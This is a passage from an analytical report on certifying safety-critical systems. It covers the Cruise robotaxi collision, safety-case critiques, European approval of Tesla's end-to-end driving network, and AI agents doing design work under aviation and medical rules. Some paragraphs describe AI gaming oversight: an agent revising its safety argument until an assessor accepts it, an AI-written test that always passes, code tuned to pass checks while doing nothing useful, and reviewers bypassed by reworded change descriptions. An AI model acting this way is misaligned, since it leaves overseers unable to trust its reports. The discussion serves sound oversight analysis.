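Cruise staff described the sequence of events as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Under UL's approach, engineers could not drop a known hazard simply by calling it unrealistic, but they could have written the same opinion into the safety case as an argument. People can end up under a car in many ways, such as falling from a bicycle, and the taxi would have needed a safe response to all of them, not just to the rare case of one car throwing a pedestrian into the path of another. An assessor would have had to notice that the engineers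 had defined the hazard too narrowly.

Indicators might also have helped. Cruise could have counted how often its cars lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away, or moved after a collision without a person's approval. But indicators depend on accurate reports from the people who run the service. Cruise initially classified this collision as minor, and although its remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, the crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning.

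More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time the company briefed regulators that day. In most of the meetings, Cruise staff did not mention it. They tried to play a video that showed it, but connection problems may have kept officials from seeing it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff.

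The fullest public account of the collision came from investigators at Quinn Emanuel, whom Cruise had chosen and paid. The firm worked for both Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) notes that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

The main objection to safety cases is that people write them to defend a conclusion they already want to reach. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its makers had prepared a safety case that should have identified the fire risk. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

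The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the safety case method has a built-in weakness, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. The objection applies strongly to driverless cars, because by the time a company completes its safety case it may have spent billions of dollars and promised investors a launch date.

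Defenders of safety cases reply that an independent assessor can look for what the writers missed, but this works only if the assessor is willing and able to disagree. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod project's independent adviser had not checked the work properly. UL's decision to allow internal assessors is a weakness, because an employee whose colleagues are waiting to launch may find it even harder to object.

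Engineers can also build disagreement into the safety case. Ratiu and colleagues write an opposing claim for each important claim they doubt, then look for evidence that the opposing claim is true. This comes close to what Leveson wants. But the method depends on someone thinking of the right objection, and a team can easily write weak objections that it knows how to answer. SPIs, by contrast, do not depend on persuading anyone. If the taxi's network misses too many pedestrians, the claim is false however well the maker argued for it. The maker still chooses what to measure and where to set the threshold, though.

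Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and focus them on risk. Fixed rules would not necessarily be better for driverless cars, since a company could follow every rule and still miss a hazard that the rule-makers had not foreseen. A safety case at least gives critics a specific claim to challenge, but that benefit is largely lost if the only critic works for the company and nobody else can read the case.

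### If an AI wrote the design and the safety case

AMLAS provides fill-in-the-blank templates and UL 4600 provides long lists of topics, so an AI agent could draft much of a safety case. It could also train the network, choose between candidates and write the log of reasons. UL 4600's scope includes tool qualification, so the maker should consider how errors in its development tools could affect safety. But the standard's published scope does not require that a person design the car or write the argument.

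An agent might produce a more thorough safety case than a human team, because it could check every prompt element against every part of the design. But the design and the safety case could share the same blind spots. If the agent never considered what the taxi should do when a person is underneath it, it would probably leave that hazard out of both.

Adding a second AI as a reviewer might not help as much as it appears to. SMIRK's team had several people inspect its requirements separately, then used the overlap between their findings to estimate how many problems remained. In the simplest version of this method, if one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is:

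20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The reviewers have found 25 different problems, so about five remain. The calculation assumes the reviewers searched independently. Two copies of the same AI model might each find 20 problems, with 19 in common. The estimated total would then be 21, all of them already found, even if there were 40 more that neither copy could recognise.

An agent could also revise its argument until the assessor accepted it, so acceptance would partly measure how persuasive the agent was. To guard against this, the assessor would need to see the original test results as well as the agent's account of them, and to choose some tests the agent did not know about in advance. The assessor would also have to know where the data came from, why the smaller claims support the top claim, and which assumptions, if false, would defeat it. A personal statement of understanding, as Bloomfield proposes,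 would be a useful check on the assessor too.

Someone had to ask what Cruise's taxi would do with a person underneath it, and keep asking until the engineers could show that it would stay still, to find the problem. That takes knowledge of streets, cars and accidents more than knowledge of neural networks. A human assessor with that knowledge and the power to stop a launch could keep people in charge of deciding whether a car is safe enough to release, even if the company left almost all of the design to AI.

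## Vehicle approval of end-to-end driving networks

A driverless car's software is easier to assess when people can inspect its parts separately. Several developers have been replacing those parts with one large network trained to drive. If approval rules favour designs that people can follow, we would expect them to have slowed this change.

In a modular system, engineers divide driving into stages. Suppose a woman stands at the kerb looking at her phone. The perception module detects a pedestrian standing still one metre from the lane. The prediction module estimates a 10% chance that she will step out, and the planning module slows the car. Each module may consist largely of neural networks, but engineers chose what data passes between the modules and can read it. If the car fails to slow, they can check whether the perception module failed to detect her, the prediction module misjudged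 the chance that she would step out, or the planning module chose the wrong response. Investigators of the Cruise collision could reconstruct the car's mistakes in much the same way.

An end-to-end network learns to turn sensor data directly into a path, or into steering and braking. Developers compare its output with what a good driver did and adjust all its weights together. Nobody designs it to calculate the chance that a pedestrian will step into the road, though it may learn to calculate something similar. It may instead slow down because of a pattern that nobody has identified.

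### Why developers moved to end-to-end learning

Tesla made the most visible switch to an end-to-end network in early 2024, when it gave US customers version 12 of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. According to the release notes, a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets.

In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gave several reasons for using end-to-end networks. He said engineers struggle to write rules for human judgement, such as whether to cross briefly into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. He also said information is lost between modules. For example, if a perception module outputs only "bird" and a position, it discards the cues that show whether the bird is about to cross the road or stay put. Elluswamy also cited the "bitter lesson" that general methods that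 make use of more computation tend to outperform hand-built ones.

The British company Wayve has built its business on end-to-end learning since 2017. It hopes to sell one system to many carmakers and adapt it to new cities by adding data rather than new rules and detailed maps.

Waymo has only partly adopted end-to-end driving. Its researchers published an end-to-end model called EMMA in 2024, but reported that it could handle only a few camera frames at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power. In December 2025, Waymo described a system for its cars that developers can train as a whole, but whose parts still exchange explicit lists of objects and road features as well as learned signals. A separate layer checks the planned path before the car follows it.

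### The case for keeping the structure

Mobileye, which supplies driver assistance systems to many carmakers, is the best-known defender of engineered structure. In 2016 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Mobileye co-founder Amnon Shashua showed mathematically that in some cases end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training separate parts. As a rough illustration, suppose the right action depends on four things, each of which can take ten forms. Separate modules might learn the 40 forms one at a time, while a network that treated every combination as new would need examples of all 10,000 combinations. This is a worst case, since real networks carry over much of what they learn from one combination to another. Tesla also has a very large fleet from which to collect examples.

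Copying human drivers also causes a problem of its own. A small mistake can put the car somewhere a good driver would never have been, so the training data contain no example of how to recover. If the network errs with probability ε at each step, and then keeps driving badly, the expected number of bad steps in *T* steps is about:

ε*T*²/2

A minute of driving at ten decisions a second has 600 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of an initial error, the network will average 0.06 such errors a minute, but it would average 18 bad steps if it never recovered within the minute. Developers reduce this problem by adding examples of recovery to the training data and by training in simulation. The problem also affects modular systems whose planner learns by imitation.

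The argument that matters most for approval is that faults are harder to find and fix in an end-to-end network than in a modular system. In a modular system, an engineer can increase the distance the car must keep from pedestrians by changing a number. To make the same change in an end-to-end network, the engineer has to change the training examples or the scoring, retrain, and check that nothing else got worse. Developers can have the network display the objects it detects, or describe its decisions in words, as Wayve has done. These outputs help engineers, but they do not prove which information determined the steering.

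Neither side has results that settle the argument. Waymo has the strongest published safety record, but it also uses more sensors, detailed maps and a restricted service area, so no one can tell from its record how much the structure of its software contributes.

### Declaring compliance or asking permission

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, not the quality of a computer's driving. The federal regulator, NHTSA, does not approve designs beforehand, so Tesla could replace its driving code with a neural network without first explaining the change to the agency. NHTSA can investigate afterwards, demand information and seek a recall. Some states add their own controls, including California, which requires permits for driverless cars.

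A recall can still change how a car drives after it is on the road. In 2022 Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars because FSD let them roll slowly through stop signs. At that time engineers could disable the rolling-stop feature. A network trained on human drivers, many of whom do not stop completely, could learn the same behavior without anyone adding it, and engineers would have to retrain the network to remove it.

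Europe uses type approval, in which a national authority approves a vehicle design before anyone may sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect on 22 September 2024, contains the main rules for systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. UNECE is the United Nations body that hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules.

#### What UN Regulation 171 asks a maker to explain

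Regulation 171 combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents and processes, physical tests, and monitoring after sale. In the audit, the manufacturer must give "a simple explanation of all the functions", including how the system responds to different conditions. It must list every input and describe how each affects the car's behaviour. It must also explain the software in outline, name the design methods and tools, and show how it arrived at the system's logic. The authority then judges whether the manufacturer's explanation of its safety concept is "understandable, logical".

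This comes closer than any other driving rule to requiring people to understand the mechanism, but the maker can satisfy much of it without describing what happens inside the network. The maker could explain that the front camera is used to detect vehicles and that dirt on the lens makes the car slow down, without saying how millions of pixels combine to turn the wheel. The regulation also requires the maker to state the function of each "unit", defined as the smallest part the audit will consider. That definition does not prevent a maker from treating a whole driving network as one unit.

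The maker must have a safety management system that covers design, development, production and operation, with regular independent internal audits. The maker must demonstrate this system to the authority every three years, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The hazard analysis must include situations in which a system with no fault misreads its surroundings, which ISO 21448 covers. The maker signs a statement that its strategy will not compromise safety, and the authority signs the assessment.

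The manufacturer declares what the system can do, such as the highest speed at which it avoids a pedestrian crossing the road. The system then has to show the required behaviour in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. If an authority ran one test ten times, a system with a true success rate of 80% would have about a 38% chance of succeeding at least nine times. The 90% threshold would be far too low for a driverless car, but Regulation 171 allows it because the driver is supposed to catch the failures.

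After sale, the maker must notify the authority of any crash it learns of that caused an injury needing medical help or set off an airbag, if the system was on in the five seconds before the crash. It must also report at least once a year on matters such as distance driven, system failures and drivers who stopped responding. If the maker modifies the approved type, it must tell the authority. The authority may then accept the change, ask for more tests or require a new approval.

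#### The regulation for cars without a supervising driver

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for cars that drive themselves. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules were expected to enter into force about a month later. One version, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as UN Regulation 185, is for countries that use type approval. The other is a global technical regulation that countries such as the United States can incorporate into their own law.

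Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, prove that their simulations are credible, and show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also monitor and report on its performance, and fit equipment that records safety data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a documented safety case and simulation, track and road tests among the duties in the parallel text.

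These rules give the safety case more legal weight than UL 4600 does, because UL 4600 is a voluntary standard. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the engineer Siddartha Khastgir calls the rules' approach "technology neutral". A maker can therefore submit either a modular or an end-to-end design. The maker must argue that the car is safe, and legible software may make that argument easier to write, but the published summaries do not mention any requirement that the software be legible.

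### How Europe handled Tesla's system

Tesla could not get an ordinary approval under Regulation 171, because its system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on all kinds of road. It instead applied through the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which allows new technology that does not fit existing rules if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as those rules require.

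Some of the mismatch came from the network's structure. Regulation 171 was written for more modular designs. Under it, makers declare separate features, such as lane keeping and lane changing, each with its own speeds and conditions. A single network that does everything has no such natural divisions. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, explains that the approval includes individual exemptions because current law does not fully apply to an end-to-end system that works "as a single entity".

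#### What RDW examined

RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of work. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its staff spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads and made more than 1,000 test runs. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. This was a serious examination of how the system behaves, but RDW's public account does not mention any attempt to explain how the network reaches its decisions.

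For the approval, RDW compared Tesla's test vehicles using FSD with recent Teslas that did not have it. This accounts for the age and equipment of the cars, but perhaps not for differences between the drivers. If trained test drivers supervised most of the FSD driving, they may have caught mistakes that an ordinary owner would miss.

RDW bases much of its safety argument on the driver. In April, it said that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, it gave the same reason for a weaker claim, that the system was "at least as safe". Traficom likewise describes the driver's attention and intervention as the primary means of managing risk.

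That makes the driver's attention part of what the authorities approved. Suppose the network alone would crash once in 10,000 kilometres and drivers prevent 99% of those crashes. The car then crashes once in a million kilometres. If the network becomes ten times better, but drivers relax and prevent only 90%, the crash rate stays the same. Regulation 171 warns that people supervise a system less as it improves.

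#### Conditions and objections

The approval was valid only in the Netherlands at first, though other EU countries could choose to recognise it. RDW required monthly reports instead of yearly ones. It said that by mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the country "without any relevant incidents".

That is only about 600 kilometres per car. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so ordinary driving over the fleet's total distance would result in about 0.1 deaths on average. The early record could reveal a system that crashed constantly, but it provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

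Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. RDW says it must protect commercially sensitive information, and *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed. In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had also given RDW its own published safety statistics. Independent researchers called these statistics misleading marketing, according to *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (NL Times, 2026). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and said it had not relied only on the company's data. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*).

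RDW's reply answers the charge that it simply accepted Tesla's marketing, but it does not let anyone else repeat the comparison. The road safety group ETSC objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting in private might open roads across Europe to Tesla's system based on one national decision.

Other governments assessed the system themselves. Finland's Traficom questioned whether drivers could take back a moving steering wheel quickly enough on an icy road, and how the system would overtake on winding roads with poor visibility. It also noted that a deep learning system may struggle in situations it has not been trained for. Its most specific complaint was about a setting that let the car exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. France and Germany also pressed for changes.

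*Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi) describes the version that emerged in the autumn. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved the new speed setting.

| | Approved in April 2026 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Margin above the speed limit | Up to 50% | Up to 10%, reset to zero at each start |
| Hands on the wheel | Not required while the driver is attentive | Required above 130 km/h |
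| Warnings to inattentive drivers | Original timing | Earlier |
| Name | FSD Supervised | Tesla Assisted Driving |

About a dozen EU countries had recognised the approval by early December, and a vote on EU-wide approval is due on 15 December 2026. At least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65% of the population, must vote in favour. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France, one of the strongest critics, now plans to do so. Approval is not certain because, according to Jakobi, the European Commission said in a letter that the system still needs technical changes. If the proposal fails, the national approvals will lapse after six months.

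### Whether good outcomes can replace understanding

Tesla's European evidence measures the combined performance of car and driver. Driverless fleets test the software more directly, and Waymo's is by far the best studied.

Researchers calculate Waymo's figure of 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries by dividing its crashes by its mileage and comparing the result with police records and traffic estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Many minor human crashes are never reported to police, while Waymo has to report even small ones, so researchers adjust the human figures upwards. They also try to allow for Waymo's driving more in busy city centres. Both adjustments rely on estimates, but errors in them are unlikely to explain a 94% difference.

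Insurance claims avoid some of these problems. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, examined liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. Waymo's advantage was almost as large when compared with recent human-driven cars with modern safety equipment. Like most of this research, the study is limited by Waymo's participation. Liability claims also leave out crashes in which Waymo was involved but not at fault.

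These results are a good reason to let Waymo's cars keep driving. Road injuries are common enough to count, unlike catastrophic aircraft failures. If a fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers do over hundreds of millions of miles, requiring an explanation of its network before letting it continue would probably lead to more deaths.

Outcome data are much less useful when a regulator has to decide something new. They are available only after the cars are on the road, and they cover past versions in past conditions. An average can also hide a specific danger. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 cases, some after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. Nobody had been hurt, so the problem did not show up in injury statistics. People found it by watching the cars,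 and engineers then needed to know enough about the software to correct it.

One company's good crash figures also don't show that another company's network is safe. A driverless end-to-end system needs its own crash record, and until it has one, its maker must persuade a regulator with tests and a safety case.

### What the approval rules changed

None of these rules required engineers to explain how a driving network turns camera images into steering. US self-certification required no explanation in advance. Regulation 171 required a description of the system's functions, its inputs and the outline of its software, which a manufacturer can provide even if nobody fully understands the network. RDW approved Tesla's system mainly on the basis of how it behaved and how it supervised the driver.

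The European rules limited the product's speed, tightened its monitoring, required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at high speed and removed a misleading name. These are all limits outside the network that people can specify and check. There is no public sign that any authority asked Tesla to divide the network into modules, or that Tesla considered doing so to win approval.

Europe also imposed a delay, and Dutch drivers got the system about two years after Tesla gave its first end-to-end version to American customers. Hands-free driving on ordinary roads would have needed an exemption even with modular software, so the delay does not show that regulators were resisting illegible designs. Ford also had to use Article 39 for its hands-free motorway system. The end-to-end design needed exemptions of its own, which may have added some work, but not enough to make Tesla choose a different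 design.

If the EU approves the system, even that small disadvantage should disappear. Traficom says that the Commission would then have to adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology, which would take about two years, and that every manufacturer could use them afterwards.

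## AI systems doing the design work in certified organisations

The approval rules for driving networks limit what a car may do but let the maker decide how to build the software. The maker can now hand much of that work to AI. So can a company whose product contains no learned system, because AI agents also write conventional code and other AI tools draft the documents that show a design complies. Such a product is not covered by the rules for learned systems but by older rules on design organisations, engineering tools and evidence, which were written on the assumption that people would do the designing.

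### Who answers for an aircraft design

In Europe, a company that designs airliners needs a design organisation approval under Part 21 of the EU's aviation rules. EASA grants it once the company has shown that it has the staff, procedures and internal checks to produce designs that comply with the safety requirements. The company can then, among other things, approve minor changes to its own designs without asking EASA first.

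EASA's *21.A.231 Scope*, which combines these rules with the agency's guidance, describes who signs. Compliance verification engineers, normally one for each subject, check and sign each piece of evidence. They may work alongside the people who prepared it but must not have created it themselves. The airworthiness office checks that the evidence is complete. The head of the design organisation then signs a declaration that the whole design complies.

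According to EASA, that last signature "confirms that the procedures as specified in the handbook have been followed". The handbook is the company's own description of how it works. The head must understand Part 21 and know enough to answer EASA's questions on major issues, but does not have to be able to explain how the flight controls work. No single person could understand every part of an airliner, so Part 21 relies on specialists. The company must show that it has enough specialists with suitable experience and that it assesses their competence.

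Only a natural or legal person can hold the approval, so an AI agent cannot. EASA's guidance assigns the checking and signing to people but does not require a person to produce the design or the evidence. If an agent creates the evidence, any engineer who reviews it automatically counts as someone who did not create it. The company can then comply with only one person knowing the evidence, whereas previously at least two did, its author and its checker.

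### Medical design controls

Medical device makers follow ISO 13485, the international standard for their quality systems. It requires them to plan the design, record what the device must do, review the work at set stages and control later changes. They must also verify that the design meets its requirements and validate that the device meets its users' needs. For an intensive-care alarm, verification might measure how quickly it sounds, while validation might test whether nurses can hear it on a busy ward.

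The FDA's old quality system rule required the person who approved the design requirements to sign and date them. It also required each design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the work under review. The regulation that replaced it in February 2026 incorporates ISO 13485 by reference. That standard requires companies to include the departments concerned and other specialists in design reviews and to record who took part, but it does not expressly require an independent reviewer.

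The FDA inspects device makers but does not approve them as design organisations, and medical rules have no close equivalent of the single person who declares that a whole aircraft complies. The rules do require competent staff and defined responsibilities. Companies must also validate the software they use in their quality systems, with more effort where the risk is higher. An AI agent could therefore draft an alarm's requirements, code and test plan if the company validated the agent where necessary and competent people reviewed its work.

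### When engineers must qualify a tool

Aviation has the most developed rules for relying on a tool's work. Tool qualification means producing evidence that engineers can rely on a development tool when nobody otherwise checks its output. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, provides the guidance.

A program called a code generator can turn engineers' diagram of an autopilot's control rules into source code. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the bodies that publish DO-178C, explains that the generator needs no qualification if engineers verify the code independently of it. If they skip the review of a Level A program because they trust the generator, they must qualify the generator at the strictest level, TQL-1.

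A tool's qualification level depends on what an error in the tool could do and how critical the flight software is. In *DO-330/ED-215* (2013), Pothon explains why one group of checking tools is treated more strictly. DO-178C requires engineers to look for errors in several ways, and a company may want to use a tool's results to justify dropping a further check that the tool does not perform.

| Level of the flight software | Tool that could insert an error | Checking tool used to justify dropping other checks | Ordinary checking tool |
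|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives, many of them about how the tool was developed. TQL-5 has 14 and treats the tool as a black box. Most tools that need qualification are at TQL-5, and many other tools do not need it. For instance, projects usually do not qualify their compilers, because they test the compiled program.

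ISO 26262 applies similar reasoning to cars. Engineers decide whether a tool could introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one. If it could, they estimate how likely they are to prevent or catch the error by other means. A tool whose errors they would almost certainly catch gets the lowest "tool confidence level" and needs no qualification. They may qualify a tool at a higher level by testing it or by assessing how its maker developed it.

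Until recently, regulators had published little about AI tools of this kind. In late 2025, Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank found that EASA's AI roadmap had no guidelines for using AI in development (*Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework for Certification*). In its September 2026 paper, EASA said it wants each area of aviation to apply a "risk-based filter" to AI tools inside approved organisations. If a safety-related activity relies on a tool's output without full, independent verification, EASA says the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This policy is not yet a binding rule. For other industries, the draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA (2026).

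### An AI agent that writes flight code

Under this approach, an AI agent can write the autopilot's code without being qualified itself if people verify all of the code as they would a human programmer's. This keeps people closely involved but limits the time the agent saves. If a careful reviewer gets through 150 lines an hour, an agent that writes 12,000 lines overnight creates 80 hours of review.

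The company will therefore want AI to do some of the checking too. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, gives an example of what can go wrong. An engineer asks a language model to write a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets its expected answer by calling the same function, so it passes whatever the function does. The test would still count towards coverage, and a reviewer in a hurry could easily miss the problem.

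Under DO-178C, independent checking normally means a check by someone other than the developer, but a tool may do the equivalent work. An AI reviewer that only looks for errors might need only tool qualification level 5 (TQL-5), which requires no evidence about how its makers trained it. The company would still have to state which errors the reviewer must detect and show that it detects them. The Forum for Aeronautical Software notes in another paper that the company should also explain how it ensures that the tool is deterministic.

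Seres, whose company sells AI tools for this work, called qualification "currently not feasible for LLMs" in September 2025. Reliability may be harder to show than determinism, since engineers can often make a fixed model repeat its answers. By the 3/*p* rule, an AI reviewer would have to catch 3,000 planted errors in a row to show that it misses fewer than about one in a thousand, and the result would apply only to errors similar to those planted.

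A company can also use AI to write an ordinary code generator and then qualify the generator. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, tools used to build a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 need qualification themselves if nobody verifies their output. But if engineers thoroughly verify the generator's code, they do not need to qualify the AI that wrote it. After checking that one program, they can rely on all the code it generates.

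#### A trial with car software

Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, tested an AI coding assistant at AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier. Developers could ask it to generate or edit code, or to verify code against rules based on car industry standards. The assistant could run the verification itself, but developers could also run it on any code at any time. The reasoning was that a model that has just written code is badly placed to judge whether the code needs scrutiny.

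Nine developers used the assistant on production projects for two weeks. They reported using the verification tool most, including on code they had written themselves. This suggests that engineers may value AI for checking code at least as much as for writing it, though the group was small and the usage was self-reported.

Zinovyeva and colleagues also compared generated functions with AUMOVIO's existing code. The generated C code broke fewer of the rules than the engineers' code, but the researchers attribute this to how the checkers score code, not to better quality. The model's instructions included the same rules. The checkers also only matched text patterns, so they could not track how data moves through a program. A company that accepted code based on such a score would mostly learn how well the AI had followed the scoring rules.

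Letting one AI review another's work does not necessarily solve this. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the way a change was described swayed automated reviewers. An attacker who could keep rewording the description got past the reviewer in every case tested.

### Automated search for a network architecture

The same filter gives a weaker result when the AI's output is a neural network. Suppose the makers of the ice advisor let a search program try 10,000 network structures and keep the one that scores best. EASA's learning assurance for aviation requires them to describe the chosen structure and verify the trained network. If they do so independently of the search program, they have a good case that the program needs no qualification.

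Nobody can review a network's weights as they would flight code, so verification consists mainly of tests and an expert review of the data. The tests may be good, but the engineers learn little about the design from them. If an investigator asked why the network had 14 layers, the engineers might only be able to say that this version scored best.

Like a search program, Daedalean's engineers relied on measurement to improve their runway network, but they had reasons for each change, which they could reconsider when results were poor. A search program can also exploit weaknesses in the scoring much more thoroughly than a small team can. For example, if frames from the same flight are in both the training and validation sets, the program will tend to choose the network that best memorises flights.

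### An AI that drafts the evidence

Xcert AI, a Swiss start-up, makes software that helps engineers with certification paperwork. Ryan reports that EASA chose it from 50 submissions as one of ten finalists for a competition at its AI Days in September 2026. The company's chief executive told The Air Current that the product is an assistant and does not replace human experts.

In a six-month trial with the European Space Agency, the software drafted system and software requirements for a mission control system. The chief executive said that about half the output was of expert standard and that total effort, including review and corrections, fell by 57%.

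People therefore spent 43% of the usual effort. If all the requirements take about equally long to write, rewriting the weaker half from scratch would have taken 50% of that usual effort. The engineers must have repaired many of the weaker drafts instead of replacing them, and they cannot have spent long on the good ones. The time they spent may have been enough, but the published figures do not show how many errors the reviewers missed.

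Which design tasks an organisation gives to an AI also matters. In all the regimes for learned systems, people's role is firmest in deciding what a system must do. If an AI drafts the requirements, the people correcting them are more likely to notice a badly worded requirement than a missing one.

Companies may also be tempted to check only samples when there is a lot of text to verify. Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank are building a database of aviation regulations for AI tools to use. They found that verifying all of it by hand would take extremely high effort, so they are testing random checks. If 1% of entries were wrong, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But this check would leave most of the errors in place, and it would fall short of the full verification that EASA expects if a company wants to avoid qualifying the tool.

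### Proof as a substitute for understanding

A machine-checked proof could verify AI-written code without anyone reading every line. Engineers state a property precisely, and a proof checker confirms that it holds for every input covered by the proof. Aviation regulators already accept such evidence under DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C.

*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that combines proof with AI coding. A language model writes a Java program, other software converts it into mathematical models, and three verification tools examine the models. One checks individual functions, another looks for problems such as deadlock across the whole program, and the third proves that certain properties always hold. When a check fails, FORGE turns the failure into an instruction to the language model, which tries again.

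Wei and colleagues tested FORGE on controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that looks for gas leaks. All 15 runs ended with code that passed every check. None of 30 attempts without feedback did, and compiler feedback alone was not enough. They write that the developer "never has to read the formal models".

People still did a lot of the design. The underwater vehicle's controller has 613 lines of code, and its specification has 51 requirements, about one for every 12 lines. These define the controller's modes, the events it responds to and the conditions for moving from one mode to another. Much of this detail resembles what DO-178C calls low-level requirements. The researchers say that writing the specifications took substantial effort.

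An AI could write the specification as well. The proof would then show that the code met the specification, but nobody would have read either. A useless program can also meet its specification. Suppose the only requirement for an autopilot is that it never pitches the nose by more than ten degrees. A program that never moves the controls meets that requirement. An AI that keeps revising its code until the checks pass may well find such a solution, and only someone who knows what the autopilot is for would see that a requirement is missing.

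The proof also depends on the software that converts the Java code into models. FORGE proves statements about those models, so an error in the conversion could make a faulty program look correct. A company that relied on FORGE to replace other checks would probably have to qualify the conversion software and the verification tools. It would not have to qualify the language model, because the tools would verify the model's output.

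Proof can replace much of the work of checking code, and may do it better than people, but it cannot show that the specification describes a safe aircraft.

### What the signatures missed on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had that kind of fault. Its larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added a function called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. At first MCAS operated only when the aircraft was flying nose-high and making a hard manoeuvre. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the manoeuvre condition and let it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A single faulty sensor could now trigger it repeatedly. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

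The software did what its designers had specified, so a proof that the code met its specification would have succeeded without preventing the aircraft from crashing.

People had designed MCAS, and the approvals were valid. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, as the American system allowed. The chief project engineer, who had approved the change to MCAS, later told investigators for a US House of Representatives committee that he had not known it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing's certification documents had not assessed MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Engineers knew the individual facts, but the people responsible for the whole design did not put them together.

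A rule that people must design aircraft would not have prevented the MCAS failure. The project lacked someone who knew how the system worked, understood what a faulty sensor would do to the pilots' workload, and had the authority to stop the change. If AI agents had done the engineering, fewer people might have known even the separate facts. On the other hand, an agent that checked every change against the whole safety assessment might have noticed that MCAS relied on a single sensor.

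After the crashes, the human-readable design helped engineers identify the rule that had caused the harm and write a better one. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once for each event, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls.

### Whether any rule forbids AI design

None of these rules forbids a company from letting AI design an aircraft system, a medical device or a car's software. They require a legally responsible company, competent people who review or sign the work, and either verified output or a tool that the company has shown it can rely on. An engineer who barely reads an AI's work can still meet the signing requirements, and the documents may look the same as if the engineer had read it carefully.

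Part 21 gives EASA one way to notice that people have withdrawn from the design work. An approved organisation must get the agency's permission before it significantly changes how it manages design, and EASA counts a substantial reduction in the number or experience of staff as such a change. If a company replaced most of its engineers with AI agents, EASA could refuse permission because too few experienced people remained to answer for the designs. However, EASA has set no minimum number, and a company that kept its engineers but gave the design work to AI might not need permission.

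## Whether certification could keep agent design in human hands

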